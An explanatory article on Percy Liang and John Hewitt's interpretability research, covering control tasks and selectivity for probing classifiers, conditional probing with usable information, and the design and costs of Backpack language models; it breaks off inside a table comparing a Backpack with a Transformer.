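# Percy Liang's interpretability work: control tasks for probes and Backpack language models

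## What probes are and what Liang and his co-authors set out to do

Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford University. He has worked with John Hewitt, then a doctoral student there, and other colleagues on methods for finding out what happens inside language models, a field called interpretability. Language models are programs that learn to predict text by training on large amounts of it. Interpretability is hard because a language model turns every word it reads into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and does all its computation on those lists. Training sets the numbers, and people can learn almost nothing by looking at them.

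Between 2019 and 2024, Liang and his co-authors wrote four papers on interpreting language models. Two of them are about probes, the small classifiers that researchers often train to recover some property of a word from a model's vectors. When a probe succeeds, researchers conclude that the model has learned the property, and these two papers examine whether that success reveals something about the model or only what the probe itself learned. The other two are about whether one can build a language model whose parts people can read and edit, instead of trying to interpret a model that wasn't designed for it.

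Probes are still in everyday use. Shone and Dunlap (2026) name them among the field's common tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

### Words, vectors and probes

The sentence *They fish where the fish are* has six word tokens (occurrences of words) but only five word types (distinct words), because *fish* occurs twice. A representation is the vector a model computes for a word or a text. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe use fixed representations, which give each word type one vector, so both occurrences of *fish* get the same vector. A contextual representation depends on the surrounding words, so the two occurrences can get different vectors.

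They should differ, since the first *fish* is a verb and the second is a noun. Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each token with its grammatical class, and it is the standard test case in this literature. Linguists have tagged large collections of text by hand. The Penn Treebank, which Liang and Hewitt used, has 45 tags, which distinguish singular from plural nouns.

To probe a model for parts of speech, a researcher runs it over the tagged sentences and saves the vector it computes for each token. The model does not change. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the human tag from the vector alone, and measures the percentage of tokens it tags correctly in sentences it did not see in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained their probes on up to 39,832 sentences.

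The simplest classifier for the job is a linear probe. Write *h* for the vector of one token. The probe computes

$$s = Ah + b$$

where *A* is a table of learned weights with one row for each tag and *b* holds one learned constant for each tag. Each tag's score is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and the tag with the highest score wins. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer and the constants left out, it computes

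$$s = W_2\, g(W_1 h)$$

where *g* replaces every negative number with zero. That small step makes the probe much more flexible, because it can now respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can pick out.

Researchers disagreed about whether to use simple or complex probes. Those who favoured simple probes wanted to find information that is easily accessible in a representation. Others argued that a model might encode a useful property non-linearly, so that a linear probe would miss it, and that complex probes tended to show the same trends as simple ones. Hewitt and Liang noted that there was little consensus in 2019 on how to design probes.

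They studied ELMo, which Matthew Peters and colleagues published in 2018 and which did much to make contextual representations popular. Its bottom layer, the word-level input layer, builds a vector from a word's spelling without using context, so both occurrences of *fish* start with the same vector. The two layers above it are contextual. Each is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the sentence word by word in both directions while updating a memory of the words it has processed. The two vectors for *fish* already differ at the first contextual layer, and a researcher can probe either contextual layer to see what it has added.

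### Why a high score is ambiguous

Even if the probe tags 97 percent of tokens correctly, it may have learned parts of speech itself from the thousands of correct answers in its training data. Its accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that ELMo had learned them.

If a representation's vectors preserve everything in the sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them that it could have learned from the sentence directly. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, the blog post that accompanies the 2019 paper, Hewitt compares this to a neural network learning to recognize objects in photographs. Nobody concludes from the network's success that the camera, which only passed the picture along, learned to recognize objects.

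Real representations can cause this problem without being perfect copies, as long as they preserve the word's identity. The word *the* is almost always a determiner, so a probe that can identify *the* from its vector only has to memorize the tag. Words like *fish*, whose tag changes with context, are the minority. The same blog post describes a toy language in which linguists recognize three parts of speech but the model's representation separates only two classes. A probe that relied only on those two classes would reveal the missing distinction. But if the vector also encodes the word's identity, the probe can memorize which words belong to which part of speech, and its score no longer shows the gap. Hewitt's post calls this the probe confounder problem, in which the probe combines signals unrelated to the property in question and learns the rest from its training labels.

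So a probing experiment can support only a narrower claim than "the model knows parts of speech". According to Hewitt, it can show that the representation has features that predict the property, and that a particular family of functions can use them after a particular kind of training on a particular dataset. The functions must do this on held-out examples, and better than with some baseline representation. Nearly all of these conditions concern the probe or the experiment. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had suggested thinking of probes as thermometers. Hewitt and Liang preferred to think of them as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

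The baseline in that list was the main safeguard before 2019. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from context, and compares the results with those from the trained network. As Hewitt and Liang recount, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that probes on untrained LSTM networks tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained ones. Probes on the trained networks did clearly better only when Zhang and Bowman gave the probes less training data. Hewitt and Liang found a similar result with an untrained network that kept ELMo's word-level layer and put a random bidirectional LSTM on top. An MLP probe reached 97.1 percent accuracy on this network, compared with 97.0 percent on ELMo's second contextual layer.

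The simplest reading of those two figures is that training taught ELMo's second layer nothing about parts of speech. But the two probes may reach the same score in different ways, because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it, and word identity may be easier to recover from that scrambled version than from ELMo's upper layer. Comparing ELMo with an untrained network can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't directly measure how much the probe can do by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang built control tasks to measure this, using made-up tasks that a probe can solve only by memorizing.

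Untrained networks are still a useful check on probes and other interpretability methods. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods, including probing, can produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialized networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found what looked like meaningful brain activity using the standard statistics of the time.

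One might hope to escape the whole difficulty by measuring information directly, with no reference to any probe. Mutual information is the standard quantity for this. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Here *Y* is the property, *R* is the representation, and *H* is uncertainty, usually measured in bits. If *fish* were a noun half the time and a verb the other half, its tag would have one bit of uncertainty, and a vector that determined the tag would carry one bit of information about it.

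But this definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted version has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text, since someone could in principle break the code, but only the plain text helps a person who wants to know the topic. For the same reason, a scheme that gives every distinct sentence its own arbitrary serial number scores as well as BERT, a widely used contextual model from Google. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its tags, so by this measure a language model never improves on raw text.

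Tiago Pimentel and colleagues had argued in 2020 that probing should be seen as an estimate of mutual information, and took this result to mean that probing has little point. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded instead that mutual information was the wrong target. This seems right, because a representation is interesting when the model has made a property easier to find, and how easy it is to find depends on the probe. Their alternative therefore counts only the information that a chosen family of probes can use.

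### From vectors to predictions

Researchers add a probe to a model from outside. The work on building a more readable model starts instead from the model's existing task, predicting the next word. After *They fish where the fish*, the model should give a high probability to *are*.

It does so by computing a score, called a logit, for every item in its vocabulary. (The items include fragments of words as well as whole ones. The vocabulary in Liang's experiments has 50,257 of them.) A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

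$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of item *w*. Imagine a vocabulary of three words in which *are* has logit 2, *swim* has 1 and *is* has 0. The probabilities come to about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding 1 to a word's logit always multiplies its odds against any other given word by *e*, whatever the other logits happen to be. Anyone who knows exactly what a part of the model adds to the logits therefore knows how it shifts the odds.

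The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. To calculate it, researchers average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, then raise *e* to the result. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing at random among twenty equally likely words. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. Researchers who change a model's design to make it easier to interpret need this number to see how much worse the change makes its predictions.

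Most language models compute their logits with a Transformer, a design from 2017. It keeps one vector for each token and passes these through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, weighted by relevance scores the network computes, and a small non-linear network then transforms the result. Only the last step, from the final vector to the logits, is a plain weighted sum. By then the vector at the second *fish* is a complicated function of everything before it, with no separate contribution from the word *where*.

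*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) begins with the phrase *The CEO believes that*, after which a model may favour *he* over *she*. The bias seems to come from the word *CEO*, because replacing it with *nurse* reverses the bias. Someone correcting the model would want to make a single change to *CEO* that takes effect wherever the word appears. In a Transformer, almost any such change has complicated effects that vary with the context, so a repair that works in one sentence may fail or do damage in another. The paper proposes the Backpack, a model that gives every vocabulary item several fixed vectors and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them.

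### The four papers

Hewitt is the first author and Liang a co-author of all four papers, so the claims in them are not Liang's alone. Hewitt and Liang wrote the 2019 paper on control tasks alone. Kawin Ethayarajh and the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning joined them for the 2021 paper. Their method, conditional probing, measures what a representation adds to a baseline such as ELMo's word-level layer. They used it to settle a question about ELMo's layers that the 2019 experiments had left open.

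The Backpack paper, which John Thickstun wrote with Hewitt, Manning and Liang, took a different approach. It appeared in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In a Backpack one can calculate what each fixed vector contributes to the logits. This shows how the vector affects the next word, so one need not train a probe for that question and worry about what it learned. The calculation does not test whether the model has a concept such as "noun". The last of the four papers, *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024), is by Hewitt, Chen, Lanruo Lora Xie, Edward Adams, Liang and Manning. They tried to fix each of a model's errors from one simple example, such as a statement of a country's capital, and turned to the Backpack because it was designed for targeted changes of this sort.

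### Liang on interpretability

Liang's remarks on understanding models are mostly about a different method, which traces a prediction back to the data behind it. He and Pang Wei Koh developed one such technique in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In February 2018 he told Marquart (*Transparent and Interpretable AI*, 2018) that it tracks how a single training example affects a particular prediction. In June 2022 he guessed on the CS224U Podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022) that within ten years people would build models differently, "hopefully more modular, hopefully more trustworthy and understandable". The Backpack paper came out the following year. In May 2024 he told Imbue (*Percy Liang, Stanford*, 2024) that because of GPT-3 he had gone from finding new ways to break models to trying to understand them, use them and study their social impact.

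According to a summary by TubeGraph, Liang said in an October 2024 episode of Unsupervised Learning, *Co-Founder of Together.AI Percy Liang on What’s Next in Research*, that interpretability had become harder since 2017 because researchers often have no access to a model's weights or training data. Better probes and architectures do not remove this obstacle. His current project, Marin, develops models fully in the open, and his homepage still lists among his research questions how to attribute a model's predictions to its training data.

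## Control tasks: testing whether a probe reads a representation or learns the task

Hewitt and Liang designed a control task for each linguistic task they studied. Researchers can use a probe's accuracy on the control task to judge how meaningful its accuracy on the linguistic task is.

### Building a control task

Suppose a toy language has five words and four tags, and its two training sentences are *they love music* and *love is blind*. The control task assigns each word type one tag at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears.

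| Word type | Real tag in *they love music* | Real tag in *love is blind* | Control tag everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| they | pronoun | | verb |
| love | verb | noun | adjective |
| music | noun | | noun |
| is | | verb | noun |
| blind | | adjective | pronoun |

*Love* is a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other, but its control tag is *adjective* in both. (*Music* drew its real tag by luck.) Now train one probe to predict the real tags and another probe of the same design, on the same vectors, to predict the control tags. Test both on new sentences and subtract:

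$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose the test sentence is *music is love*. A probe that recognizes the three words from their vectors and has memorized their control tags gets all three right. Neither context nor anything the model has learned about grammar helps. If a word never occurred in training, the probe can only guess its control tag, so the best possible score is the share of test tokens whose word types occurred in training, plus a few correct guesses.

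For the Penn Treebank, Hewitt and Liang drew the control task's labels from the 45 real tags in proportion to how often each occurs. Always guessing the most common tag therefore gives about the same accuracy on the real and control tasks.

A high control score shows that a probe can memorize tags word by word, but not that it did so on the real task. A probe with low selectivity may have read parts of speech from the vectors, but its accuracy is weak evidence that it did.

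### What the 2019 experiments found

Hewitt and Liang ran most of their experiments on ELMo's first contextual layer. Their default MLP had 1,000 hidden units. They also tried the most popular way to restrain a probe, dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside it to zero during training. The table gives their tagging results in percent.

| Probe and setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
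|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, 40 percent dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, 40 percent dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the default MLP probe beats the linear one by only a tenth of a point. The MLP also learned nearly all the random tags, so its lead may come only from its greater flexibility. Even the linear probe memorized many of the random tags.

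Dropout made the MLP slightly less selective. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 made it much more selective and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. With so few units, the probe has little capacity to memorize thousands of arbitrary word-tag pairings, but enough to learn whatever regularity the vectors contain. Training on fewer sentences also made tagging probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of pairings. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also made them more selective, but only at some settings.

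Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as *rental equipment*, but worse at singular proper nouns. For instance, they tended to tag *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP was detecting signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, and combining them into a distinction that ELMo itself may not make.

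Their other task was dependency edge prediction, where the probe must find each word's grammatical parent. In *they love music*, the parent of both *they* and *music* is *love*. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules for its parent: the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The simple probe here is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors together through one table of weights.

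With default settings, the bilinear probe found 89.0 percent of parents and the MLP with one hidden layer found 92.3 percent. That MLP scored 93.0 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. After Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity as well as accuracy, the bilinear probe reached 91.0 percent, the one-layer MLP 90.5 and an MLP with two hidden layers 92.8. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. After tuning, however, only the two-layer MLP's result supports that conclusion, and its selectivity was only 3.0, compared with 7.9 for the bilinear probe.

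### The layer puzzle

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, but selectivity was higher on the second layer. Their comparison also included the untrained network described earlier.

| Representation | Linear probe: real accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP: real accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
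|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The control task helps explain why an MLP probe tags words as accurately from the untrained network as from layer 2. Its control-task accuracy, calculated as tagging accuracy minus selectivity, is 95.5 percent on the untrained network and 88.2 percent on layer 2. Word identity is easier to recover from the untrained network, so a probe there can rely on memorized tags. A probe on layer 2 can rely on them less but tags equally well, which suggests that layer 2 contains other information useful for tagging.

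The same reasoning might explain why probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2. Layer 1 is closer to the word-level input, so its advantage may come from word identity and not from a better representation of grammar. Selectivity can't settle this, because it shows that memorizing is harder from layer 2 but not how much either layer contributes after controlling for word identity.

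### The objection: use the best probe available

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole idea of holding a probe back. They took the goal of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a representation *R* and a property *Y*. A probe gives a lower bound on it:

$$I(R;Y) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H_q(Y \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct tag. Better predictions reduce the loss and bring the bound closer to the true amount of information, which a weak probe can only underestimate. On this view, researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, and "the representation encodes it" versus "the probe learned it" is a false choice.

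They added two complaints about control tasks. First, the tasks don't resemble language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always gets the same label, and the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Second, selectivity penalizes memorization, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language, since people have to memorize words. They also read the mistakes over *Systems* differently, arguing that because MLPs make fewer errors overall, a researcher who prefers simple probes will misjudge the representation more often.

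The complaint about memorization seems to me weaker than the argument from mutual information. People do memorize words, but the tags a probe memorizes come from the Treebank's annotators, so they aren't evidence of what ELMo learned. The conclusion of the mutual information argument does follow if mutual information is the right target. But then probing has little point, as Pimentel and colleagues accepted, because the raw sentence always carries as much information as the vectors.

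Pimentel and colleagues trained large MLPs on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared the results with fastText, which gives each word type one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors can't have less information than fixed ones, but for part-of-speech tagging the estimated gain from BERT was positive in only five languages, with a maximum of 8.8 percent in Korean, and negative in the other six, down to −4.2 percent in Turkish. They attribute the negative figures to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a limited training set. So even these deliberately powerful probes were measuring, in part, how easy the information was to extract. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but don't attempt one.

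Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task. They argued that selectivity and Pimentel's comparison with fixed vectors are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe, although the two measures had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe that predicts them. On ELMo's layer 1, the total was 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for control tags.

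### Usable information and conditional probing

The 2021 reply from Hewitt and colleagues was that mutual information ignores the work of extraction, as in their example of the encrypted document. In its place they adopted a measure that Yilun Xu and colleagues had proposed in 2020, usable information, or V-information. It starts from a chosen family of probes, *V*, and takes the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

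$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe *f* gives to the correct label after reading *R*. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty that results:

$$I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R)$$

If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Suppose a vector holds two independent numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the property is whether they differ. The vector determines the property, so the mutual information is one bit. But no weighted sum of the two numbers does better than guessing, so a linear probe gets zero bits of usable information. If the next layer computes whether the numbers differ and stores the result as a third number, usable information rises to one bit while mutual information doesn't change.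 Researchers hope to detect this kind of computation in language models.

The drawback is that the answer depends on *V*. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of *V* as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, and they deliberately don't say which family is correct. Their reply therefore explains why one might want a simple probe even when a bigger one scores higher, but it doesn't prove that simple probes are better.

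They then returned to the layer puzzle. The usual way to use a baseline is to probe the representation *R* and a baseline *B*, such as ELMo's word-level layer, separately, and subtract:

$$\text{Perf}(R) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

Perf is any measure of performance. This goes wrong when the two contain different things. Imagine a representation that encodes only whether an ambiguous word like *love* is a noun or a verb in its sentence. It is no help with *the* or *music*, so a probe on it does worse than a probe on fixed word vectors, and the difference is negative. Yet it supplies exactly what the fixed vectors lack. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

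$$\text{Perf}([B;R]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The brackets join the two vectors end to end, and **0** is a vector of zeros that fills the empty space. The comparison now measures only what *R* adds to *B*, without penalizing *R* for leaving out what *B* already provides. When performance is measured as the negative of the average loss, the result estimates the usable information that *R* adds.

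Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo with linear probes, using the word-level layer as the baseline. For a coarse set of 17 part-of-speech tags, the usual subtraction gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The gap shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of layer 1's apparent lead came from information that the word-level layer already had. The 2019 suspicion was therefore partly right, but layer 1 is still ahead, and layer 2's higher selectivity did not mean that it represents parts of speech better. For grammatical relation labels, the gap shrank proportionally less, from 0.18 bits (0.99 against 0.81) to 0.13 (1.00 against 0.87).

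They found a clearer effect in RoBERTa, a Transformer with twelve contextual layers. Under the usual subtraction, part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that this fading is mostly a loss of information already present in the word-level layer, and that the part-of-speech information that layer can't supply persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

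### Control tasks in 2026

Researchers still use control tasks in their original form. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve properties through 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia language models, tracking selectivity instead of raw probe scores. For properties of two- or three-token sequences, they built the control task by giving each pair or triple its own random value.

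Others have used control tasks but changed what the probe has to memorize. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the vector at one token of a model's written reasoning, inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the probe ranked a successful vector above an unsuccessful one 84 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

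Position is an obvious shortcut for the probe, because vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built one control that gives every position its own fixed random label, and another that shuffles the real outcomes among vectors at the same position. Probes scored about 62 percent on the fixed labels and 55 percent on the shuffled outcomes, so position accounts for only part of the result. On a causal judgement task with Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the real probe scored 52 percent, slightly below the fixed-label control. Neither control accounts for token identity, which might also be a shortcut.

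A random-label control can resemble a control task but test something different. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) probed models that forecast quantities such as electricity use. Their probes stayed at chance on random labels, never above 26.4 percent accuracy. This is a useful check that the test data haven't leaked into training. But a probe can beat chance on unseen examples only if something about the labels carries over from training, as a word's fixed tag does. Nothing carried over here, so the control can't measure memorization by type, and subtracting its accuracy changes almost nothing. In their main model, the first layer's feed-forward network, the small non-linear network that follows attention, raised probe accuracy by 20.4 points before the subtraction and 20.3 after it.

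Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that their experiment needs no control task. They trained linear probes to read from a word's vector how many times it contains a given letter, and made sure that no word appeared in both the training and test data. Memorizing the count for *apple* therefore doesn't help, because *apple* isn't in the test data. The argument holds for memorization, since a probe would score at chance on a word-type control task by design. But the vectors may encode spelling in some form, and the probe may have learned to count from it. Using a linear probe makes that less likely, but splitting the data by word can't rule it out.

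### Decodable information may go unused

The letter-counting experiment also shows how a sound probing result can mislead readers about how well a model performs a task. Datta and colleagues asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, and the models did little better. Yet probes recovered the count from the word's last token with more than 80 percent accuracy at most layers, even when the model then answered wrongly. In the two models they examined most closely, the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer.

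Control tasks and conditional probing test what a probe can get out of a representation, so they don't show what the model uses. To find that out, researchers have to interfere with the model. Yanai Elazar and colleagues, for example, removed the directions that a linear probe relied on and measured how the model's predictions changed. Such tests are hard to do cleanly. When Kim and Kim tried to erase single properties from a forecasting model, they had to remove between 33 and 94 percent of the vector's dimensions in their main tests. Relative to how much they removed, this damaged the forecasts more than a random-label control did in six of nine cases and less in three, and they called the result inconclusive.

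## How a Backpack language model works and what it costs

A Backpack divides next-word prediction between two networks. A small network computes a set of sense vectors for each vocabulary item, and these are the same in every context. A Transformer processes the text so far and computes a weight for each of those vectors. The Transformer's own vectors never enter the prediction directly, so context can affect the prediction only through these weights.

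### From words to logits

Like most language models, a Backpack has a table with one row of learned numbers, an embedding, for each vocabulary item. Write $e_x$ for the row of item *x*. The small network, a feed-forward network (FF), turns that row into *k* sense vectors:

$$C(x)_1, \ldots, C(x)_k = \mathrm{FF}(e_x)$$

In most of their 2023 experiments, Hewitt and colleagues used 16 sense vectors per vocabulary item. With 50,257 items and 768 numbers in each vector, learning every sense vector separately would have required more than 600 million parameters. Instead, a network with about 46 million parameters computes them. It processes each item separately, so *bank* has the same 16 vectors in every text.

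The Transformer, meanwhile, computes a contextual vector for each position in the text. From these, one last attention step computes the contextualization weights. The weight on sense $\ell$ of the word at position *j*, for predicting the word that follows position *i*, is

$$\alpha_{\ell ij} = \frac{\exp(q_{\ell i} \cdot r_{\ell j})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_{\ell i} \cdot r_{\ell m})}$$

where $q_{\ell i}$ and $r_{\ell j}$ are weighted sums of the numbers in the Transformer's vectors at positions *i* and *j*, with separate learned weights for each sense. Exponentials are positive, so no weight can be negative. Dividing by the total makes the weights for each sense number add up to one across the words so far.

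The model then adds up all the sense vectors in the text, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

The logit of a candidate word *w* is the product of $o_i$ with that word's embedding. Because everything after the weights is addition and multiplication, the logit splits into separate parts:

$$z_w = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij} \left( e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell \right)$$

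In this linear readout, the term in brackets is the score that one sense of one word gives to *w*, which is the same in every context. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) describes these scores as the meaning of the sense, and the weight as the sense's importance in a particular text.

Some older models fit the same equations. For example, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours is a Backpack with one sense per word and equal weights, so it ignores word order. The name "Backpack" suggests a more orderly bag of words, because the weights in a Backpack language model depend on word order.

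### A worked example

In a simple example, the prefix is *the bank*, the only candidates for the next word are *river* and *loan*, and each word has two senses. At full weight, sense 1 of *bank* adds 2 to the logit of *river*, and sense 2 adds 2 to the logit of *loan*. The word *the* adds nothing to either logit.

| Word and sense | Score for *river* | Score for *loan* | Weight | Added to *river* | Added to *loan* |
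|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the*, sense 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| *the*, sense 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| *bank*, sense 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| *bank*, sense 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Logit | | | | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The weights for each sense add up to one across the two words. *Bank* gets a weight of only 0.2 for sense 1, so the other 0.8 goes to *the*, where it has no effect.

Softmax turns logits of 0.4 and 1.6 into probabilities of about 23 percent for *river* and 77 percent for *loan*. Deleting sense 2 of *bank* lowers the logit of *loan* to 0 and its probability to about 40 percent. No other number in the table changes, because the Transformer computes the weights from the embeddings, not the sense vectors.

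### What is exact and what stays opaque

In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of calculation on Backpacks they had trained. At each of 300 positions in a test text, they found the ten sense contributions that added most to the logit of the target word. When they removed each one in turn, the logit changed by the calculated amount to within rounding error. Removing all ten together typically cut the word's probability to about a thirtieth of its original value in an ordinary Backpack. Removing ten random contributions made almost no difference.

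The calculation can't explain the weights. In the example, it shows that *loan* scored highest because sense 2 of *bank* had a weight of 0.8, but not why the Transformer computed that weight. The network that computes the weights has 124 million of the 170 million parameters in the largest 2023 Backpack, and it is as hard to interpret as any other Transformer of its size.

An exact contribution may also mean nothing to a person. People usually inspect a sense by listing the words it scores highest, but every sense scores all 50,257 items in the vocabulary, so a short list leaves out most of its effects. Hewitt and colleagues ask in their discussion section whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable, and answer, "No, but we believe no architecture is." They think a Backpack does offer a guarantee about how each sense affects predictions. How useful that is depends on whether the senses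 have specialized in something a person cares about.

### What the senses encode

The model is trained only to make better predictions, and nobody specifies what its senses should be. Still, senses with the same number tend to play a similar role across many different words. The labels below come from the Backpack paper.

| Sense | Label | Word | Some of the highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
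| 3 | Next word piece | *pizza* | *cutter*, *tracker*, *maker* |
| 7 | Associations of proper nouns | *Apple* | *macOS*, *iCloud*, *Siri* |
| 12 | Relatedness | *tasty* | *culinary*, *delicious*, *taste* |
| 14 | Objects of verbs | *build* | *bridges*, *wall*, *rapport* |

For *science*, sense 3 makes *fiction* and *denial* more likely, sense 10 does the same for *settled*, and sense 8 for *experiments* and *rats*. The senses correspond to different ways of continuing a text that mentions science rather than to dictionary definitions. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the numbering is consistent across words because one network computes the senses of every word, or because the Transformer learns to weight senses with similar roles in similar ways.

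The split between river and loan in the example is therefore an idealization. Skianis and colleagues looked at *rock* in one of their ordinary Backpacks and found that the two senses most specific to the word both mixed geology with music. One favoured *punk*, *metal* and *shale*.

Hewitt and colleagues measured how much the senses capture about word meaning with four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related pairs of words are. They compared the sense vectors of the two words in each pair and correlated the results with the human ratings. A score of 1 would mean that the sense vectors and the human ratings ranked the pairs in the same order.

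| Vectors | SimLex999 | SimVerb3500 | RG65 | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B word embeddings | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, least similar sense | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |

Sense 12 beats GPT-J-6B, a Transformer with about 35 times as many parameters, on every dataset except RG65. The measure in the last row, which treats two words as similar only if all 16 of their senses are similar, works best on SimLex999. The scores show that a Backpack stores a lot about word meaning in vectors people can inspect. They don't show that it represents meaning better than GPT-J does, because the comparison uses only GPT-J's fixed word embeddings, and a Transformer can form much of its representation of a word in later layers.

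### The cost in 2023

Hewitt and his co-authors trained Backpacks of three sizes on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. They compared each one with a Transformer the same size as the Transformer inside it, so the largest Backpack, with 170 million parameters, was compared with a Transformer with 124 million.

| Measure | Backpack, 170M | Transformer, 124M |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on OpenWebText | 20.1 | 20.2 |
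| Perplexity on Wikitext | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| LAMBADA accuracy, percent | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| BLiMP accuracy, percent | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| Seconds per batch | 0.36 | 0.26 |

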